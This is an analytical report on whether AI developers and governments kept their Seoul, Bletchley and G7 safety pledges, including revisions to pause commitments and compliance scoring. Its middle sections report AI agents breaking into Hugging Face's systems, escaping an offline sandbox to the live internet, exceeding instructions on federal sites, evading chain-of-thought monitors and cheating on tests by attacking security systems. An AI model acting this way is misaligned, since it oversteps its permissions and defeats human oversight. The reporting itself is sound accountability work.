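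The companies then gave themselves more discretion in their own frameworks. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". It could leave a dangerous system running without violating its framework if it decided the risks were justifiable.

Meta's wording is firmer, since the company says it will stop development if it cannot bring a critical risk down. But that risk level applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophe scenarios. If a rival's model could already do the same, the threshold would not apply, however dangerous both models were. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also left themselves room to take competitors' behaviour into account. When one company lowers its standards, the others can then lower theirs without breaking their own rules.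 OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons partly avoids this problem because it compares a model with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

The companies at Seoul had offered their frameworks as evidence that they were keeping their word, and loose wording weakens that evidence. There is still a serious argument for flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on regardless. The science is also young, and a company that commits to a bad test may end up working to pass the test instead of managing the risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a framework whose purpose is to help a company learn.

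Some companies have shown that firmer wording is possible. Naver says it will test its models again every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. OpenAI counts AI self-improvement as critical if a leap like the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and the pace lasts for several months. An outsider would still need the company's data to check either one, but would know what to ask for. If a framework uses "as appropriate" or "may", the company can produce all its records and still argue that it never had to act.

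## Seoul: the promise to halt if risks cannot be controlled

Loose wording weakens the halt pledge most, because a company would have to give up more to keep that promise than any other. In AGORA's copy of the text, companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" only in extreme cases, when no safeguards would be enough. In other cases, a company whose model reaches a risk threshold may continue only if it judges that its safeguards will keep the remaining risk below that threshold.

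The pledge relies on companies setting their thresholds early. A company that decides in 2024 what would be too dangerous can think about it calmly, because it has no finished model, no waiting customers and no rival about to launch. Once it has all three, stopping is expensive, and its managers have a strong incentive to conclude that the danger is smaller than it looks. An Anthropic board member quoted by Semafor compared committing in advance to Ulysses "tying [ourselves] to the mast", while explaining why Anthropic had stopped doing so.

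The Seoul commitments give no outside body the power to make a company keep its promise to halt. Each company that signed sets its own risk thresholds, mostly tests its own models, and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. It can also change the thresholds if it explains why. Several companies have rewritten their rules, some more than once.

### How the rules changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception to the company's rule against releasing a dangerous model without sufficient safeguards. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasoned that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk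 for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception immediately drew criticism.

When OpenAI's safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI did not promise to announce when this factor changes the group's judgment.

Anthropic originally went further than OpenAI. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), quoted by PC Gamer, it said its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The table shows the main changes since then, based on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on OpenAI's framework.

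| Date | Company and version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, 2.0 | A model able to copy itself and adapt would trigger stricter safeguards | Such a model would trigger more tests and faster preparation |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, 2.1 | Anthropic would define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | It would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved up a level |
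| April 2025 | OpenAI, 2 | No exception for what rivals do | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, 2.2 | Level 3 security excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, 3.0 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay only in certain competitive situations |

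Anthropic explained the smaller changes, sometimes convincingly. In 2024, for example, it said it no longer believed the self-copying abilities it had first listed were dangerous enough to need level 3 safeguards. The May 2025 change is more awkward because Anthropic first put level 3 safeguards into effect that same month. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. That may well be right, but companies are most likely to accept such an argument when a requirement starts to cost them money.

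Version 3.0 was a much bigger change. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risks are under control, and Anthropic has to catch up with them.

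Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so version 3.0 does not require Anthropic to delay in such a race. People who want a halt pledge worry most about this case. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. It lists version 3.1 from 2 April 2026, 3.2 from 29 April and 3.3 from 26 May, and METR's *Published company policies* also includes a version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June, after version 3.3 took effect, and still called on Anthropic to reverse its retreat from the pause commitment.

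There is less evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. It urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing, but its main recommendations to Meta do not mention pausing. Meta's threshold already took into account what rivals' models could do. Google DeepMind's chief executive has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

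### Whether stopping alone reduces the risk

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for version 3.0. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it finished. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that no company could build some safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible".

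Its main argument was that if a careful developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research, which could leave the world less safe. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is a serious argument, but the fact that competitors will continue is not enough to support it. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 5.9%. If one stops and the other two carry on as before, the chance falls to about 4%. For the total to stay the same, the risk from each of the other two would have to rise to about 3%. So Anthropic has to show that its absence would make its competitors considerably more dangerous, or that its safety research reduces everyone's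 risk by a similar amount.

A company without a leading model may have less influence on governments and less to study. But a public halt by a leading developer might also make it easier for others to slow down. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the unilateral promise before keeping it had done the company that kind of harm.

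By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But none of the companies offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that their support depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that could be checked.

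### The AI Safety Index

The finding that four leading companies had weakened their pause pledges comes from the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The index assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. Institute staff collected public documents, press reports and answers to a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

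Anthropic scored highest, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the reviewers share these worries. Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. One records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey, which only five of the nine did. The institute has to take on trust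 what those five say about how they implement their policies. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, which let customers build their own safety controls.

These are good reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which readers can check against the companies' own documents. The finding is plainly correct for Anthropic. For OpenAI, "weakened" is fair but "voided" would be too strong, because the company attached conditions to its exception and kept the rule that requires it to halt.

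### What stopped in 2026

Within weeks of the index, OpenAI began describing pauses in its training, and Anthropic did the same in November. The table groups these pauses by cause, because a company that stops after an accident is not necessarily keeping its Seoul promise.

| When | What the company held back | Main reason | Did a threshold trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | A break-in at another company by OpenAI's agents | Mostly no |
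| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on its Astra model that did not meet new security rules | Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking | Yes |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Both of the above | Partly |
| September, until 1 October | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its strongest models | An agent in training reached the live internet | No |
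| From November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse needed to improve | Unclear |
| November to January | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model | Security and alignment | No |

During a hacking test in the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, presented the two-week pause as a response to both this incident and the early results on Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dated the pause from the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra was not involved. The break-in therefore seems to have been the main cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision in general terms. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted him as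 writing that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety.

The clearest case of a threshold changing a company's behaviour came on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required the slowdown. The governments at Seoul had hoped for roughly this, that a company would set a threshold in advance, announce publicly that a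 model might have reached it, and hold back some of the work.

But OpenAI did less than its own rule seemed to require. It had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it continued with the Astra work that met the new rules. It could argue that it had only failed to rule out Critical by then. On 1 September it formally placed Astra at the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards good enough for release, so the rule on halting was never formally in force. It released Astra two days later. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

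Whether the release kept the halt pledge depends on how good the safeguards were. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

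The results on monitoring were less encouraging. OpenAI relies partly on software that reads a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI stressed that the model was following the testers' instructions, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Still, without a stated limit on acceptable risk, an outsider cannot tell whether the remaining risk was below it.

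OpenAI had already faced one dispute over how to read its thresholds. In February, the Midas Project accused it of releasing a coding model, which OpenAI had rated High for hacking, without the required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. OpenAI's wording gave both sides some support, because it required such safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" but linked the danger to models that can also act for long periods without human direction.

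A network security failure, not a threshold, led to OpenAI's September pause. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". That assumption failed within a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run under new security rules.

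*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again. It resumed training on 1 October, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*.

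Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. In August, Axios noted, it had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI.

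Of the two measures, the release limit is closer to the Seoul promise, because it makes release depend on whether a safeguard works. The training delay looks more like a voluntary precaution. It may also have little effect, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In Anthropic's favour, it delayed training even though its policy no longer contained a general duty to pause.

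### The statement against Anthropic

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the promise the company had dropped in February. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want faster AI development. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

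Tegmark was also among them, so the statement and the index are not entirely independent judgements. Many of the signatories presumably objected to more than the wording of one policy. But similar complaints had begun as soon as version 3.0 appeared. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many informed outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought such promises from any AI company were worthless.

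When it made the February decision, Anthropic had argued that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This argument deserves some credit, because retreating openly is better than quietly making a threshold meaningless. But it does not answer the complaint that other people had relied on the original promise.

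### Whether a revision breaks the pledge

The companies' right to revise their approaches covers all eight numbered commitments, including paragraph IV, which contains the halt pledge. A company that cited this right to drop the pledge altogether would be reading it too broadly, because that reading would reduce all eight commitments to a promise to publish explanations.

The companies justified this flexibility by citing "the evolving state of the science". Anthropic's 2024 decision about self-copying models and its complaint about ambiguous biology tests both fit that reason well. Its argument about competitors does not, because a rival's decision to press ahead is a fact about the market. On this reading, a company may move a threshold because it has learned something about the danger, but not because keeping the threshold has become a commercial disadvantage.

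A better defence for companies is that the Seoul text allows them to define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", so a company could call a risk intolerable only if it adds to the risk rivals have already created. OpenAI's exception is probably consistent with the commitment on this reading, particularly since OpenAI must announce any use of it and did not rely on it when releasing Astra. But thresholds are also supposed to be assessable, and a threshold that depends on private judgements about several competitors is very hard to assess.

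The strongest case for a breach by Anthropic rests on the policy it wrote in February. Under paragraph IV, a company has to set out processes for continuing only if the remaining risk stays below its thresholds. Anthropic now has a firm duty of this kind in only two competitive situations, so its policy has arguably fallen short of the commitment since version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic would break the halt pledge itself only if it built or released a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and nobody has shown that it has done so.

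A company can also comply with the text but defeat its purpose by revising its framework just as a model approaches the threshold. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by applying the definition of Critical it had published in 2025 and acknowledging that the model met it. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, and a fair test of the new version is whether a model like Astra would still count as Critical.

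## What governments did after signing

Governments also made promises to one another at Bletchley and Seoul. These were easier to keep than the halt pledge, because most required little more than money, staff and meetings, and none required a minister to give up revenue or let a rival get ahead. The table lists the main ones, along with the G7's May 2023 promise to set up a working group on generative AI.

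| What governments undertook | Where | Deadline | Did they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared scientific assessment of the risks | Bletchley, Seoul | Before the Paris summit, February 2025 | Yes, on time, and again in 2026 |
| Public bodies able to test advanced models | Bletchley, Seoul | None | Yes in Britain and the US, less clearly elsewhere |
| Cooperation among those bodies | Seoul | None | Yes, slowly |
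| Proposals for common thresholds of severe risk | Seoul | Before the Paris summit | No |
| The Hiroshima AI Process | Hiroshima | End of 2023 | Yes |

The governments committed more firmly to scientific reports than to thresholds. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, as published by the Australian Department of Industry, ministers from 27 countries and the EU "resolve" to advance further scientific reports. On thresholds they only "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. A government that made a real effort to develop proposals and failed could say it had kept to those words. The "no" in the table means that no proposals appeared.

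### The scientific report

At Bletchley, governments backed a report on the state of the science and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate someone to an advisory panel, and the UK institute provides the staff who run the project. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide what goes in. The report contains no policy recommendations, which helps explain how governments as far apart as China and the United States could support it.

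An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers said they looked forward to the final one "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". The first full report, to which 96 experts contributed, appeared on 29 January 2025, 12 days before that summit opened. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into deliberate misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which may act too early on weak evidence or wait too long for strong evidence.

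The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, written with more than 100 experts, came out on 3 February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Bengio's team had also published two short updates in late 2025, because a yearly report was going out of date too quickly. The 2026 edition reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in tests before release was weaker evidence of how they would behave afterwards. It also reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

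The report is the clearest success among the governments' promises. The promise also seems to have made a difference, since it is hard to see who else would have commissioned such a report and persuaded so many governments to nominate people to it. But in 2026, TIME reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition after supporting the first. Most of the leading developers are American, so a report without US endorsement has less influence on the companies that matter most.

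### Institutes with new names

Britain built the largest government AI institute. It began with the £100 million that Rishi Sunak's government had given its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and later had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate laboratory on AI and biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

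The American institute started with about $10 million, less than a tenth of the British sum, inside a standards agency with many other duties. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Some other countries gave the job to existing bodies, which makes their spending hard to compare. France linked several agencies under a new name, INESIA, without creating a new legal body. Australia signed every government text at Seoul but did not announce its own institute until November 2025.

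None of this clearly breaks a promise. In the leaders' declaration at Seoul, governments supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create institutes "and/or other relevant institutions", so a country could comply by setting up a small office. Public funding is also a poor measure of an institute's ability to test models, because even a well-funded institute needs companies to give it access to them.

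Both leading institutes changed their names and missions in 2025. On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He could do this by announcement because the institute has no independent legal status. By its own description, it is still a directorate of the science department.

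In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute had never had the power to impose any. CAISI kept the institute's work on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. It also began assessing foreign models and took on defending American companies against what Lutnick considered burdensome regulation abroad.

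Britain's institute has mostly kept to the Bletchley priorities despite its new name. It does more on cybersecurity and biotechnology, the main concerns in the Bletchley Declaration, than any other public body, and it still studies whether models behave as their developers intend. Britain dropped the work on social harms, which the Declaration also mentioned, but with less urgency.

The American case is harder to defend because the United States promised at Seoul to share information and work towards compatible testing methods, but its agency has instructions to protect American companies from foreign rules. The agency can still keep that promise, but it now has a reason to resist any common standard that other governments might turn into regulation.

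### The network of institutes

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of institutes. They launched it in San Francisco six months later. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries with less expertise. The wording leaves members much discretion. They "plan" to do these things, their work "may include" joint tests, and they would share results "as appropriate".

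Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the statement of intent at Seoul but did not join in their own right. Kenya joined without having signed it. China is not a member, so the governments of the two countries that build nearly all the leading models do not meet in this forum.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". It uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke about trust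 instead, which the government presented as a condition for wider use of AI.

The network's work changed less than its title. At Seoul, ministers had planned to share best practices and test data and to "collaborate in establishing safety testing guidelines". Three members ran a joint test at the San Francisco launch, but guidance for others took longer. The network finished its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in 2026, about two years after the promise. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as covering how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities, and what records to keep.

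Two institutes can give the same model the same hacking tasks and get different results. If one allows a single attempt at each task, while the other allows ten and gives the model better software tools, the second will probably report that the model is much more dangerous. Unless both institutes describe their settings, a minister comparing the results cannot tell whether the models differed or only the tests.

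Individual members have published on harder questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole system, including the software around a model. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or cheat on the test. INESIA advised evaluators short of time and money to start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. The network's guidance can help two institutes agree on how capable a model is, but member governments have not agreed on the point at which severe risks make a model too dangerous to release.

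### The missing thresholds

Ministers at Seoul agreed that two kinds of AI capability could pose severe risks. One is a model's ability to help people outside government develop, produce, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is its ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying itself without permission. The next step was to define the level at which each capability would become unacceptable.

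Setting the threshold is the difficult step. Under the statement, a model poses a severe risk if it can "meaningfully assist" someone with a biological weapon. A search engine gives a little help and an expert tutor gives a great deal, so governments would have to decide where between them help becomes unacceptable, for whom, and after which safeguards. OpenAI has done this for itself with a fixed 2021 baseline, and ministers wanted something similar that applied to everyone.

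Britain, as co-host, described the plan in stronger terms than the text supports. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says countries "have signed up to developing proposals" over the coming months. The most visible follow-up was the OECD's public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. Governments had less than nine months before the Paris summit and brought no joint proposal to it. Neither the leaders' statement from Paris nor the New Delhi declaration a year later contains any thresholds.

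The work probably stopped for several reasons. The science was immature, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests later showed. The American government changed in January 2025, three weeks before the deadline. France had planned a much broader summit, covering jobs, energy use and public access to AI as well as safety. No government has published an explanation, so it is unclear which reason mattered most.

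Because governments had not set a common threshold, each company chose the threshold for its own promises and could change it. A common threshold would not have bound anyone, but outsiders could have compared each company's framework with it.

### Paris and New Delhi

The signatories of the Paris statement praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, without saying whether anyone had kept them. John Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025) counts 62 signatory countries, including China, along with the EU and the African Union. Press counts at the time were slightly lower.

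The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The American government issued no detailed objection, but Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not about its safety. Britain, by contrast, thought the statement took some of the dangers too lightly. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of it but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

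Critics suspected that Britain refused to sign in order to stay close to Washington. The government denied this, and that same week it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated reason reasonably well. Neither country broke a promise by refusing to sign. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders had said only that they looked forward to meeting in France, and both governments attended.

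The United States and Britain both signed the declaration at New Delhi in February 2026, as did China. It was easier to sign because it required little of them. Signatories welcomed a charter on spreading access to AI and a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that countries may use voluntarily. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States still endorsed the declaration. Three times as many countries endorsed it as had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

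### How the G7 scores itself out of 100

The most systematic record of whether governments keep summit promises comes from the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students at the University of Toronto that is independent of the G7 governments. Each year since 1996, it has selected some of the G7's commitments and scored every member on each. Kirton, the group's director, puts average compliance on AI at 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects since the G7 began, and concludes that governments do what their leaders promised.

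A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts the average linearly to a percentage, so +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%.

The group has scored four commitments since 2023 that are directly about AI. The first was to set up the Hiroshima process, for which Kirton reports a score of 100%. The second was to make sure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work", and *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) assessed it. The other two come from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and concern helping smaller firms adopt AI and using AI in energy systems. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the scores for those.

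| Member | Hiroshima process (2023) | Equal opportunities at work (2024) | AI for smaller firms (2025) | AI in energy systems (2025) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| European Union | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Germany | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Italy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| France | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
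| United Kingdom | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| United States | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 88% |
| Japan | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| All members | 100% | 94% | 88% | 88% | 92% |

The average in the bottom corner matches Kirton's 92%, but his figure covers a different set of four commitments, made between 2018 and 2023. Only the Hiroshima process is in both sets. The members also rank differently in longer records. On 22 digital commitments that the group has scored, Nancy Scott, its legal adviser, puts Britain first with 90% and Italy last with 51%. The table includes so few AI commitments that one partial score can move a country from the top to the middle.

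Of the four, only the first concerns the safety of frontier AI, and it was a promise to hold discussions. By Kirton's count, G7 leaders made 79 commitments on AI from 2023 to 2025, some of which bear directly on the promises at issue here. In 2024 leaders said they would deepen coordination between their AI institutes and develop a brand for organisations that take part in the G7 reporting framework. In 2025 they said they would raise awareness of the framework. The group scored none of these. *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024), the group's main report on that summit, includes no AI commitment among its 20. The closest was a promise to increase trust in the digital world, which scored 94%.

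By 2025, G7 leaders had shifted their attention away from AI risks. Kirton classes 21 of the 24 AI commitments from the 2018 summit as dealing with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI. A government can therefore score well on its AI commitments by helping small businesses buy AI. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, noted that rules for the leading models were mostly absent from the discussions at Kananaskis.

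### Why the scores run high

The 78% compliance average gives half marks for partial compliance, which raises it considerably. Rapson and Kirton (2024) found that G7 members had fully met only 62% of their commitments. If members fully keep 62 promises in 100, partly keep 32 and fail on six, their average is 78%. A reader who sees "78% compliance" will probably assume that governments kept about four promises in five, but they fully kept closer to three in five.

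The rules also reward activity more than results. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) treats an official's public reaffirmation of the promise as the lowest level of compliance. Internal reviews, funding, and new programmes or laws rank higher. The manual does not require the summit to have caused the action, so a government can comply by chance. That is a reasonable choice for researchers who cannot observe cabinet discussions, but it means the scores don't measure whether the promise had any effect.

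Rudolph and MacKellar required at least four "strong actions" for full marks on the commitment to equal opportunities at work. Funding research, adding AI to school lessons or working with a company to create AI jobs could each count as one. Any large government does four such things in a year regardless of the G7. The list of American actions includes a subsidy for a South Korean company's chip factory in Indiana and money for nuclear energy upgrades.

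Governments did not easily lose marks in the same report. Under its rules, cancelling relevant policies could count as acting against the commitment and bring a score of −1. In January 2025 Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had one section on supporting workers and another on civil rights. Rudolph and MacKellar wrote that the repeal weakened the government's ability to regulate AI. They still gave the United States full marks, partly because other programmes continued and partly because Trump signed an order on AI education that April. The Biden administration had taken most of the actions listed for the United States.

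Governments also write the promises that the group scores them on. In 2011, Diplomatic Courier's *Commitments skewing the results at the G20* made this complaint about the sister project that scores the G20. Ten advanced economies had received full marks for plans to cut their deficits because each had promised only what suited its own circumstances. The American deficit had grown from about 9% of national income to 10.9%. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Commentary on the report "Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation"* (2013) objected that a high score could make a promise look worthwhile even when keeping it might do harm.

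The group marks strictly in some respects. If its analysts search and find no evidence of compliance, the member gets −1 rather than a blank score. In the 2025 round, members averaged only 31% on a promise to produce a roadmap for critical minerals, which could be judged by whether the document existed. The promise on AI thresholds was similarly specific. The group never scored it because it was not a G7 commitment, but a government that had started some work on thresholds and finished nothing could well have received 50% for work in progress.

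### Japan and the United States

Japan has done more with the G7 Code than any other member, although it has the lowest average in the table. In April 2024 its government published business guidelines that direct developers of advanced AI to the Hiroshima principles. On 2 May, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched a Friends Group for countries outside the G7 that wanted to support the Hiroshima process. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Officials then recruited Japanese companies to file the first reports. Japan's 2025 AI law also relies on companies' cooperation and sets no fines.

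Japan's government has treated the voluntary Code as the basis of its policy, although it could have let the Code lapse once its G7 presidency ended. This does not show that Japanese developers are safer, and few of them build frontier models.

The United States began with a stronger domestic policy than Japan's. On 30 October 2023, the day the G7 issued the Code, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The Code only encouraged developers to share them. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make such reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump repealed the order. Eight months before the repeal, the American government had recognised at Seoul its "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models, and the order was the closest thing it had to such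 a framework.

The United States remained involved after repealing the 2023 order. CAISI still tests models under voluntary agreements, and the Commerce Department's order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 was a stronger step than any Japanese authority has taken against a developer. But the suspension order relied on a law written for other purposes, whereas companies could read the 2023 order and know in advance what they had to report.

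## Did the promises change what companies did?

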